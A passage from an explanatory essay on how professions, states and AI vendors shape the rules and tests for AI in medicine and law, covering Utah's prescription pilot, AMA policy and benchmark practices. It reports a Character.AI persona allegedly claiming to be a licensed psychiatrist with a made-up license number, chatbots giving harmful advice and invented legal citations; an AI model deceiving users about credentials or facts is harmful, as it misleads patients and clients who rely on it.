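The state also had a second doctor review the renewals that the first had questioned. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, at least one of the two doctors approved the renewal in 97 percent of cases. This method can only raise the score, because the second doctor did not review the renewals that the first had approved. If a second doctor had also reviewed those, and had questioned 9 percent of all the recommended renewals, as the first doctors did, both doctors would have approved only about 85 percent.

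The sample was small, and Doctronic's doctors made the judgments. In *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, officials said that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. That is encouraging for the AI, but it also means that the doctors are an inconsistent standard. The agreement doesn't require them to decide before they see the AI's recommendation, and seeing it first may make them more likely to agree with it. The state has since brought in an outside evaluator to check the data.

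After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the office. In cases where its doctors and its AI disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

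Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more of the cases it had been too cautious about. That may well help patients, but the 250 clean cases would then have come from an earlier version. If the company loosens the system after it passes, the count ought to start again.

### Who answers for a mistake

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warned in JAMA Health Forum about this kind of gradual change, which she called "scope creep". Once a health system has accepted a tool, its maker may change it substantially with less scrutiny than it faced at first. The Doctronic agreement allows this, since the AI office's director can approve changes to the company's plan in writing after consulting the licensing division. Mello also found the contract unclear about the company's responsibility for patients injured by the AI's errors.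 Utah has since listed her as a member of its advisory group on AI in health care.

The state's May memo shows that the worry about responsibility was justified. Doctronic's terms of service said the company couldn't be liable for malpractice, denied that its service created a doctor-patient relationship, and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. It now says that companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure themselves, and that each prescription goes out under a licensed doctor's name. It also says the licensing standards for those doctors haven't changed, which is hard to reconcile with the Doctronic agreement's promise not to discipline the named prescriber.

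Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked whether an AI prescribing system is a medical device that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must review before anyone uses it. She also asked whether federal law lets anyone but a licensed human prescribe. The FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That removes an immediate obstacle for Doctronic but doesn't settle the law, and it leaves the state's pilot as the main check on the system.

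### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah has since approved more pilots. Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, but not antipsychotics or controlled substances, and must stop if a patient seems suicidal or manic. In October 2026 the state announced three more pilots. August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercises for women. Nolla Health's system goes further by issuing first prescriptions. It assesses adults' acne from photographs and answers to medical questions, then prescribes a cream or other skin treatment, choosing only from those approved in advance. It doesn't handle severe cases.

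| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Renews drugs for long-term conditions | Renews psychiatric drugs | Issues first prescriptions for acne |
| A doctor reviews before issue | 250 prescriptions per drug group | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| A doctor reviews after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | 500 patients |
| Highest plausible rate of serious errors if the reviews before issue find none | 1.2% per group | 1.2% | 3% |

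Nolla's AI gets the least checking before it acts alone, although it makes the larger decision. The lower stakes may justify this, since a poor choice of acne cream rarely does lasting harm. Clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the AI's recommendations, though this figure again comes from the company.

Legion's standard requires doctors to agree with its AI in more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91 percent agreement rate would not have met it. If doctors reviewing psychiatric renewals disagree with one another as often as Doctronic's reviewers do, Legion could reach 98 percent only with much simpler cases or reviewers who deferred to the AI.

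The medical board has gained some influence since April. It now has a working group that comments on proposals, and the office says outside evaluators will vet new ones. Officials also asked the board to help assess about 40 proposals and several long-term ways of regulating medical AI, including clinical trials and a license like a doctor's. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reports that two of the state's main health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the experiment. Doctronic's original 12 months ended in October. The office may extend a pilot at most twice, by up to 12 months each time, and each extension requires a new decision.

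## How professional bodies shape the rules for AI

Utah's medical board could only ask the state to suspend its AI prescription pilot. Professional bodies elsewhere have stronger tools. They lobby for laws that reserve titles and tasks for license holders, use existing bans on unlicensed practice, own the codes that doctors bill with, and claim authority over what counts as evidence. Most of these tools work without anyone comparing an AI's results with a professional's.

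### Who may be called a doctor

In November 2026 the American Medical Association adopted a policy against licensing AI as a physician. The AMA said it was drawing "a clear line" between AI as a tool and the practice of medicine.

An early version is in the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), a resolution that Roxanne Tyroch, a doctor, submitted to the association's private practice section in March. She wanted the AMA to write a model bill, which any state could adopt, declaring that AI may not replace a physician in prescribing or managing care. A second bill would stop the Federation of State Medical Boards, the boards' national association, from enabling a license for AI "providers". Her reasons included Utah's pilot, a bill in Congress on letting AI prescribe drugs, and a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group in Texas.

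Neither the AMA nor the federation issues licenses, so the November policy does not change the law by itself. It gives state medical societies an agreed position to take to their legislatures. If states follow it, they will rule out schemes like the one Eric Bressman and colleagues proposed, in which an AI would earn a license through exams and supervised work. The policy sets an input standard that only a human can meet, so no AI could qualify through exam scores or patient results.

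The AMA reasonably argues that an AI shouldn't be called a physician because, unlike a doctor who harms patients, it has no livelihood to lose. But the company that sells the software can lose its business, and states already license businesses such as pharmacies and hospitals. Even if an AI can't be called a physician, the company might still be able to hold some other kind of license.

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars companies from using words that imply an AI holds a health care license or that a licensed person is giving the advice. The ban covers both advertising and the AI's own replies. The relevant licensing board enforces the law, and each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation. The California Medical Association and a large health workers' union sponsored the bill.

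The claim that a chatbot is a nurse is false however good its advice is, so the law against such claims can be justified without measuring outcomes. A company can still offer the same service under an honest description. True claims will be harder to handle. A company whose system matched doctors in a fair test would want to advertise that it diagnoses "as well as a doctor", and a board made up mostly of doctors could decide that the phrase implies a license.

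### A professional's signature

A law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in August 2025 allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy in Illinois. They may not let an AI communicate therapeutically with clients, make therapeutic decisions or detect emotions. An AI may draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it. Therapists can use AI for scheduling and billing and, with the client's written consent, for notes on recorded sessions. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, many of whose members are therapists, supported the bill.

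The legislators were responding to real harm. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association withdrew its chatbot, Tessa, after it gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders. In 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son became absorbed in one and killed himself.

Some of the evidence is favorable. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth, Michael Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders to four weeks with Therabot, a specially built chatbot, or to a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent among depressed participants who used Therabot, significantly more than on the waiting list. Staff watched the conversations and stepped in when a participant seemed to be in danger or Therabot answered badly, so the trial can't show that it would be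 safe without supervision. The trial also didn't compare Therabot with a therapist. Even if a larger trial answered both questions in Therabot's favor, it would still be illegal in Illinois.

The Illinois law also has the perverse effect of driving out products that are openly sold as therapy, which are the easiest to test. The company behind Ash, an app sold as AI therapy, stopped serving people in Illinois. General chatbots such as ChatGPT, which many people use for emotional support, remain available because nobody markets them as therapy.

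Utah chose a different rule in 2025. A company that offers a mental health chatbot there gains a legal defense if, among other things, it regularly tests that the chatbot is no riskier than therapy with a licensed therapist. This human baseline is hard to apply because few therapists record how their clients fare, but it isn't impossible. England's public talking-therapy service asks patients to fill in questionnaires about depression and anxiety at each session and publishes recovery rates for every local service. About half of the patients who finish a course recover. A regulator could give a chatbot's users the same questionnaires.

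The AMA wants a human checkpoint in nearly every medical decision that AI influences. Its standing policy defines the "qualified human" as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. That excludes nurse practitioners, even in states that let them practice unsupervised. If one of those states wrote the definition into law, a nurse practitioner could treat a patient alone but would need a doctor once she consulted an AI. The law would appear to be about software, but it would also help the AMA in its old dispute with nurses.

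Whether a doctor's signature on an AI's decisions makes patients safer depends on when she overrules it. Suppose the AI makes a yes-or-no decision correctly 95 percent of the time and the doctor 85 percent. Together they are right 85 percent of the time if she always insists on her own view, and 95 percent if she approves everything, which is no better than the AI alone. She improves on the AI only if she is right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it.

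Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. In a trial published the same year, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, against 74 percent for those who couldn't, but GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Written cases leave out the work of getting the facts from a patient, which is where a doctor may help most. Even so, a legislature can't assume that adding a doctor to a good AI system improves it.

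Requiring a doctor's signature does not ensure that the doctor will review the case. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. A licensed physician signed every denial, but the signature evidently protected few patients.

The AMA's June 2026 policies respond to this kind of case. Pierce explains in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that they oppose using AI in place of a physician's review of insurance coverage. The AMA also wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic and data behind a denial, and to have their tools audited every year and after any significant change to a model. These demands are better than requiring a signature, because an audit can reveal that reviewers approve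 everything. Doctors are in the same position as Houston's teachers, whose employer judged them with a formula they couldn't inspect, and are asking for much the same remedy.

### Suing for unlicensed practice

Every state bans practicing medicine or law without a license, so officials can act against an AI company without a new statute. In 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI under its medical licensing law. The state alleges that one of the company's characters told an investigator posing as a patient that it was a licensed psychiatrist and gave a made-up license number. The company says that its characters are fictional and that it displays warnings saying so.

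Pennsylvania is using its licensing law better than North Carolina's dental board did in 2006, because Pennsylvania has to convince a judge, while the board sent threatening letters to teeth whiteners on its own authority. Pennsylvania's case rests on a false claim that would mislead patients whether or not the chatbot's advice was good, so the case won't show what the law requires of a medical AI that makes no such claim.

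Unlicensed help that is honest, free and possibly good raises a harder legal question. Lawyers in New York have fought over this for years. Upsolve, a nonprofit that helps people with debts, wanted to train volunteers who aren't lawyers to advise people sued by creditors. New York gives these defendants a one-page form with boxes to tick, and the volunteers would have followed a written guide to help them fill it in. Most people sued over debts in the United States have no lawyer, and many lose because they never respond. But under New York's rules, only lawyers may tell someone how the law applies to their situation.

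Upsolve sued in 2022, arguing that the ban violated its volunteers' freedom of speech, and a federal judge blocked the state from enforcing the rules against them. In September 2025 an appeals court threw out that order. It agreed that the rules restricted speech, but held that the judge had applied too strict a test, which required the state to show a compelling reason for the restriction and no less restrictive way to achieve its goal. The appeals court said an intermediate test applied, under which the state needs only an important interest and a rule that doesn't restrict substantially more speech than necessary.

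The legal test a court applies determines how much evidence the profession's defenders need. Upsolve's case concerns human volunteers, but software that tells a debtor which box to tick is subject to the same rule. If judges accept a general worry about bad advice, the defenders don't have to show how many mistakes volunteers, software and lawyers make with the same form. Such comparisons are possible, and in 2003 Richard Moorhead, Alan Paterson and Avrom Sherr compared lawyers in England and Wales with advisers who weren't lawyers, all doing publicly funded legal work. They found that the advisers generally did better, and that specialization predicted quality better than membership of the profession did.

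The bar also has strong examples on its side. DoNotPay, a company that advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", settled with the Federal Trade Commission in 2024 for $193,000. The commission said that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. Courts have also fined lawyers who filed briefs citing cases that a chatbot had invented. However, the commission didn't need a licensing rule to act against DoNotPay. It used an ordinary law against deceptive advertising, which doesn't restrict products that work as advertised.

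### Billing codes

American doctors bill with Current Procedural Terminology, known as CPT, a list of codes for medical services that the AMA owns. Federal rules have made the codes the national standard for electronic claims, and licensing them earns the association far more than its members' dues do. A service without a code can reach patients, but its seller will struggle to get insurers to pay. Since 2022 the list has included an appendix that sorts AI by how much of the work it does:

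| Category | What the software does | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Detects something relevant in the data | Interprets it and writes the report |
| Augmentative | Analyzes or measures the data | Interprets the result and writes the report |
| Autonomous | Interprets the data and draws its own conclusion | Nothing at the time |

The appendix further divides autonomous systems into levels. At the lowest level, the software suggests a diagnosis or treatment, which takes effect only if a doctor acts on it. At the highest level, the software starts treatment, and a doctor has to step in to stop it.

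These categories depend on who does the work, not on how well patients fare, so an excellent assistive tool and a useless one fall into the same category. The AMA's editorial panel does ask for published evidence that a service works before giving it a permanent code. A separate AMA committee then advises Medicare on how much to pay doctors, based largely on the time and effort a service takes. An AI that saves a doctor's time may therefore reduce the practice's income, which gives doctors a reason to prefer tools that keep them involved.

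The panel has not used the codes to shut out autonomous AI. In 2021 it created a code for software that checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and reports a result without a doctor reading the image. The first such system, IDx-DR, had gone through a trial of 900 patients at ten primary care sites. It found 87 percent of the patients who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91 percent of the others. The trial compared its results with those of a specialist center, which graded detailed images on a scale that earlier research had tied to later loss of sight. This was a better standard than agreement with ordinary doctors. An ophthalmologist founded the company, which accepts legal responsibility for the software's errors.

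The AMA's policy on payment is less open than that precedent. It would have insurers and Medicare pay for clinical AI only if the system has high-quality evidence, clinical validation and "alignment with clinical decision-making that is familiar to physicians". Like a pass mark for agreement, the last condition could exclude a system that does better than doctors by weighing the facts in an unfamiliar way. Another clause makes payment depend on compliance with state licensing laws, so a state that reserved a task for physicians would also cut off payment for any AI that did the task alone.

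### Earning authority through evidence

The American Medical Association's most promising idea is the governance framework it released in October 2026 for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves (Gleeson, 2026). According to Becker's Hospital Review, the framework's principle is that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence. The framework also sets out four questions to guide decisions about liability and licensure.

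This principle is a large improvement on a flat ban because it implies that some amount of evidence would be enough, but the policy against licensing, adopted a month later, implies that no amount would be. They are consistent only if an AI can have authority without a license, for example when a hospital allows it to adjust blood pressure drugs within limits. If the AMA means that, it should name a result that would justify letting an AI act alone. Otherwise a company can't know what trial to run, and the AMA can always call the next one insufficient.

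It matters who judges the evidence. In its 2025 comments on the federal government's AI plans, the AMA called clinical experts "uniquely qualified to judge" whether a tool is valid for a given use. It also told the Senate that physicians' expertise on this question ["cannot be substituted"](AMA).

The association's standing policy makes specialty societies, clinical experts and health data specialists responsible for setting standards for AI in their own fields. Its new Center for Digital Health and AI aims to "shape benchmarks" for safe and effective use, according to Medical Economics (2025).

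Doctors need to take part because they know which side effects matter, which patients a trial has left out and when a follow-up is too short. But once they have helped choose the outcome, a statistician with no medical degree can count how many patients reached it. The AMA leaves some room for outsiders in its own proposals. It has asked for patients to have a voice in federal policy, and in October it called for the Food and Drug Administration, which answers to the federal government and not to the profession, to oversee generative AI according to risk.

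The American Medical Association wants continuing surveillance of an AI's performance, but a doctor can keep a license for decades without anyone checking how the patients did. Doctors do have to provide something like evidence of their ability at the start, by passing exams and then working under supervision for at least three years in most specialties. An AI could reasonably go through a similar stage.

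Some of this difference is fair. If a doctor with 2,000 patients makes one extra serious mistake per hundred patients, 20 people are harmed. An AI with the same flaw and a million patients would harm 10,000 before anyone noticed. A company can also change its software overnight. But an AI's scale also makes its errors easier to count, and nobody has shown that doctors whose outcomes aren't measured are safe enough to serve as the standard.

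John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, has offered a different reason for exempting doctors. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) describes an article arguing that generative AI rivals or outperforms doctors at five cognitive tasks, including diagnosis, choosing tests and prescribing. Whyte replied that performing a diagnostic test isn't the practice of medicine, which is "an art". This reply creates a problem for the AMA, because the law has little reason to reserve these tasks for doctors if they aren't the practice of medicine. If they are, performance on them is evidence about who should do them. In August the AMA gave a better version of the argument, that patients will still rely on physicians for "synthesis, discernment, and accountability". Synthesis and discernment should affect patients' results, so a long enough trial could test for them, but accountability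 is a matter of law.

### Who pays for mistakes

The AMA published a liability framework in October too, calling for clear accountability. Its standing policy says responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent the harm. Developers of autonomous systems that screen, diagnose or treat should therefore accept liability for failures and carry insurance. The policy also says insurers shouldn't pay for a system whose contract stops users from disclosing its flaws. A hospital that forces doctors to use an AI should be liable if the order prevents them from avoiding harm, and doctors shouldn't be liable for problems they had no reason to suspect.

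Most of this is sound, and it answers doctors' legitimate complaint that a law requiring their signature can leave them paying for a company's error. Doctronic's original terms, for example, denied any liability for malpractice. The AMA is less demanding of its own members. It wants doctors who use AI to be protected in line with its wider policies on malpractice reform, which favor limits on what injured patients can collect.

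Liability is also a weak substitute for measuring results. In a 1991 study of New York hospitals, Russell Localio and colleagues found that fewer than 2 percent of patients injured by negligence filed a claim. Patients of an AI service might sue even less often, since many would never learn that a prescription renewal had made them ill.

### A teachers' union sides with the medical boards

In a letter on July 30, 2026, Public Citizen and 10 other organizations urged the Federation of State Medical Boards to push state boards to oppose AI systems that renew prescriptions until the systems' legality and safety have been reviewed (Public Citizen, 2026). They also asked technology officials without licensing authority to "defer to the professional judgment" of licensing boards on medical questions. The signers include the American Federation of Teachers, which also represents nurses and other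 health workers, and the National Association of Social Workers.

The AFT had objected for years to secret scores, and its Houston local had sued over them. Part of the July letter follows directly from that case. It asks boards to require records of what information an AI relied on, what it recommended and how a clinician responded. An injured patient could use those records to find out whether a particular decision was a mistake, as Houston's teachers wanted to do with SAS's formula. The letter also asks for proof of when clinicians overrule the AI. With follow-up on the patients, such records would show whether overruling helps.

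The request for deference is harder to reconcile with the union's history. In Houston the AFT asked the court for a way to check the statistical experts' work, not to trust their expertise. The letter contains no similar demand that medical boards publish how they reach decisions or how their licensees' patients fare. Public Citizen's position is also inconsistent, since its 2011 report faulted the same boards for lax discipline.

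A defender of the letter could reasonably answer that a flawed board is still better than an office whose job includes promoting new products. But the letter presents the Utah dispute as technology officials overriding medical authority, when Utah's licensing division had signed the agreement and the medical board is only advisory. The letter makes a stronger case about evidence, pointing out that companies have relied on simulations, their own unpublished papers and comparisons made in settings unlike those where patients use the systems.

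### The three questions again

The opening section's three questions are whether a profession accepts confidential measurement, proposes a better measure and demands the same of its rivals. The medical profession's answers on AI are mixed.

Measuring doctors' performance confidentially would provide the missing human baseline. Heart surgeons have run their own registries for decades, and many other doctors belong to similar programs. The AMA has not proposed using such records to set the standard an AI must meet, and doctors' groups oppose autonomy for AI much more readily than they offer doctors' error rates for comparison.

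The medical profession has done well at proposing better measures. The ACP asked for reports of near misses and independent tests of whether Utah's system misses important problems, causes medication errors or wrongly approves and denies refills. These requests are specific, and a company could meet them. The AMA says developers should disclose, among other things, evidence on patients' outcomes, performance at similar institutions and their own conflicts of interest. The AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* also recommends training doctors before they use AI in medical records, so the association asks something of its own members too.

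The medical profession does worst when it sets standards for its rivals. The American Medical Association (AMA) thinks buyers should have information about an AI that, for the most part, patients can't get about a family doctor. The AMA's position on nurse practitioners has the same double standard.

None of this amounts to general hostility to AI. In a 2026 AMA survey, 81 percent of physicians said they used it at work, about double the share in 2023, according to JUCM. Radiologists ran the Swedish mammography trial, which could have shown that their second reader was unnecessary. The AMA could also expand the studies of nurse practitioners that its delegates voted to fund, adding a group of patients whose routine renewals an AI handles. That would cost comparatively little and produce the evidence the October framework requires.

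## How AI vendors shape the tests of their own systems

A profession can lobby to keep an AI system out of its work, but the company that sells the system usually has more control over how people test it. The company owns the software, so it decides which version a tester gets and on what terms, and it often pays for the test. It can influence what testers measure and which results the public sees, so it rarely needs to fake a result.

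### Writing the test and choosing the opponent

OpenAI wrote HealthBench and GDPval and also sells models that take them. Besides writing the questions, a company can choose the human opponent.

In June 2025 Microsoft announced that its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, had solved up to 85 percent of a set of hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. Microsoft had turned 304 published cases into a test in which the doctor or AI asks questions and orders tests before naming a disease. The answer key was strong because it used confirmed diagnoses rather than other doctors' opinions. But the 21 doctors, who averaged 20 percent, were generalists working on cases that would normally go to specialists. Microsoft also told them not to use search engines or other online sources.

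The rule against searching kept doctors from finding the published cases, but it also meant that the AI was compared with doctors working under conditions that no clinic imposes. The cases also included no healthy people and few ordinary illnesses, as Microsoft's researchers acknowledged, so the study couldn't show how often the system would order needless tests for someone with a cold.

A company can also pay for a test that someone else writes. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult unpublished math problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of the problems. Some of the mathematicians hadn't known that OpenAI was paying. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Epoch later said it should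 have been more open.

When Epoch tested the public version of o3 four months later, it solved about 10 percent of the problems. OpenAI's announced figure was for an earlier version with more computing power, and the set of problems had also changed, so the gap isn't evidence of cheating. But a buyer who read OpenAI's figure and bought the product got a different model from the one OpenAI had tested.

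### Testing many versions and publishing the best

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of the votes between them is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of the time, and a 20-point lead about 53 percent. Companies advertise their rankings on this list, and investors read it.

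*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about two million of these votes and found that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model and choose which result to make public. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025.

Picking the best score from 27 versions of a model inflates the result even when all the versions are equally good. If a surgeon with a true death rate of 2 percent could perform 200 operations under each of 27 names and publish only the best record, there would be about a nine in ten chance that the published death rate was 0.5 percent or lower. Luck has a smaller effect on the Arena because the site collects many votes. With 3,000 votes for each version, the best of 27 identical models would look about 13 points better than it is, and the advantage would fade as new votes came in. The site's operators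 made a similar point in their reply, and added that their policy on testing before release was public.

The larger problem is that a company can submit one version for testing and release another. Meta reached second place on the list with an experimental version that it had tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked around 32nd when the site tested it. The site's operators said that Meta had not followed their policy as they understood it, and they tightened the rules.

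Singh and colleagues also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with public weights together received less than a third. In one experiment, training a model partly on Arena conversations raised its win rate on a similar test from about 24 to 50 percent but did not improve its score on a test of general knowledge. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, so they had an interest in the finding. But it rests on data that others can check, and Meta's result doesn't depend on these researchers.

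### Refusing the test

Lawyers have had trouble finding out how well their research tools work. In 2024 Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale put more than 200 questions to AI tools from the two largest legal research companies, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. LexisNexis had advertised linked citations free of "hallucinations", meaning invented or unsupported statements. Thomson Reuters declined to give the researchers access to the AI in Westlaw, its main research product, so they tested another of its tools. The company then objected that they had tested the wrong product, and gave them access to Westlaw's AI.

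Researchers found that Lexis's tool hallucinated in more than 17 percent of its answers and Westlaw's in about a third. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, replied that its own testing had put accuracy at around 90 percent. The company's results can't be compared directly with the researchers', because many of the researchers' questions were deliberately difficult and some contained false premises. But lawyers could look up the researchers' questions and method, while they had only the company's word for the 90 percent.

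Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, worked with vendors on a February 2025 report that compared legal AI tools with lawyers on seven tasks, such as summarizing documents and marking up contracts. Vendors chose which tasks to enter and could withdraw. Harvey, a legal AI company, entered six and had the top score in five. LexisNexis withdrew its tool before the report came out, saying a newer version had replaced the one tested. In October 2025 Vals published a second report, on legal research. The AI tools scored 74 to 78 percent and the lawyers 69 percent, but the report included no tools from LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters.

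LexisNexis's explanation may well be true, since these products change every few months. But if vendors tend to withdraw from voluntary tests when they expect a poor score, the results will make the industry's tools look better than the ones lawyers actually use. Vals reduced this problem by disclosing who had withdrawn, though readers can't know how the missing tool would have scored.

Some software companies use contracts to stop customers from publishing tests of their products. In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published speed tests of database software in which Oracle did badly. Oracle then added a license term that barred customers from publishing such tests without its permission. Other software makers copied the term, which lawyers still call a DeWitt clause. In 2003 a New York court stopped the company behind McAfee antivirus software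 from using a similar term that also covered product reviews. The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 federal law, bars makers of certified health record software from restricting what users say about matters such as safety and usability.

AI companies can get much the same effect by closing accounts. Many of their terms of service forbid trying to make a model misbehave, which safety testers have to do. In 2024 hundreds of researchers signed an open letter asking the companies to promise not to suspend or sue people who test their systems in good faith.

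### Showing the evidence to one outsider

Anthropic went further than most companies in 2026 by letting METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster.

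That is a respectable reason, since anyone worried about the pace of AI development would not want to share its methods with every competitor. But the same evidence is commercially valuable, so withholding it also benefits the vendor, and an outsider can't tell how much each consideration counted.

METR was able to publish an estimate that would alarm some readers and to say that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But readers have to trust METR's judgment of material they can't see, much as Houston's teachers had to trust a scoring formula that only one of their experts could inspect. METR also needs Anthropic's consent to look again. A second evaluator with the same access would help, because any disagreement between the two would at least show readers how much the conclusions depend on interpretation.

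### Epic's sepsis alarm

The best-documented gap between a vendor's figures and an outside test concerns sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. Epic, the largest American maker of hospital record software, built a model that scans patients' records and warns staff when sepsis looks likely, and hundreds of hospitals used it.

Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and told hospitals that the model's AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

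In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alarm in 18 percent of stays but caught only a third of the sepsis cases. About one alarm in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

Epic had relied partly on billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, while the researchers used clinical criteria. Epic's model also counted an order for antibiotics as a warning sign, so it could score well by flagging patients whom doctors had already begun to treat. In a later Michigan study, the model ranked patients correctly 87 percent of the time when its predictions over the whole hospital stay were counted. That fell to 62 percent for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 percent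 for those made before doctors had ordered a blood culture. A vendor could accurately report only the first figure even though the model gave doctors almost no early warning.

Epic replied that the Michigan team had skipped the tuning that hospitals are supposed to do before using the model. Epic had some support from a randomized study at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where emergency patients got antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner when staff saw the model's alerts. A poor predictor can still help if it prompts a busy team to look at the right patient. But hospitals had bought the model for its predictions, and the news site STAT reported in 2021 that Epic had paid some of them incentives for using its algorithms.

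In 2022 Epic overhauled its sepsis model. It changed the definition of sepsis, made the model rely less on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. Federal rules later required makers of certified record software to show hospitals how their predictive tools were developed and tested, though in late 2025 the health department proposed removing that requirement.

The episode did not settle what the pass mark should be. In *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group of hospitals and technology companies, asks whether 95 percent accuracy in a sepsis algorithm is good enough, or 80, or 70. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he says. Accuracy is also the wrong measure, for the same reason that raw agreement with doctors is weak evidence. Epic's model classified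 about 80 percent of the Michigan stays correctly, but a program that never raised an alarm would have been right about 93 percent, because only about 7 percent of the stays involved sepsis.

### A license for AI companies

A vendor's influence over tests would matter much more if passing one earned it a license. The Cicero Institute's model bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (version 2.0, August 17, 2026), would grant licenses this way. It would create a new kind of health care provider, a company licensed to deliver care through AI. At the highest level, the company's system could diagnose, treat and prescribe drugs other than controlled substances without a person supervising each case.

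A new company would start with a provisional license, normally for at least two years. The state would have 30 days to say whether an application was complete and another 90 to decide, or 120 if the company's data collection needed a full ethics review. If the state missed the deadline, the company would automatically receive a provisional license once it swore under penalty of perjury that it met the minimum requirements for insurance, safety and reporting. That license would last 90 days, or until the state decided.

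The deadline addresses a real problem, since an agency can kill an application by ignoring it. But if the agency is late, patients would bear the consequences, not the agency. A small office could easily fall behind, and Utah's officials were looking at about 40 proposals at once. The state could limit a provisional company to certain counties, cap its patients or make doctors review its first cases, but the bill requires none of these, so an automatic license would probably begin without them. If the service saw 1,000 patients a day and made a serious error with one in a thousand, 90 people would be harmed before the license ran out.

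The caps on location and numbers would also have exceptions. With a doctor's referral or attestation, a company could treat anyone who lived in an area short of clinicians, had a severe or terminal illness, or couldn't see a human soon enough. These patients have the strongest claim to a new service, but an error would also hurt them most. A company that took many of them would look worse than its rivals unless the state adjusted the results for how ill each company's patients were. The bill mentions comparing subgroups of patients but not making this adjustment.

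### What "human benchmarks" means

To turn a provisional license into a full one, a company would have to show that its performance "meets or exceeds human benchmarks". The bill's list of definitions doesn't include the phrase. The closest the bill comes to defining it is a later clause that directs the head of the state's licensing division to write benchmarks that match "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same or a similar specialty.

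Malpractice law uses that standard to judge one doctor's decision about one patient, with expert witnesses on each side. It describes acceptable conduct and doesn't translate into an error rate. The state would have to supply the rate, and for most kinds of care nobody has measured it. The bill allows the benchmarks to include real-world outcomes but doesn't require them, so a state could grant a full license on the basis of exam questions or agreement with doctors. It could also accept certification by a private body, and the bill doesn't specify who may pay that body.

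Even with a good benchmark, the sample would matter. Suppose the state set the benchmark at serious errors in 1 percent of cases and checked 2,000 cases. An AI with a true rate of 1.25 percent, a quarter higher than the benchmark, would still pass about 18 percent of the time. A company could also apply to convert its license before the two years were up, and would naturally do so when its figures looked good.

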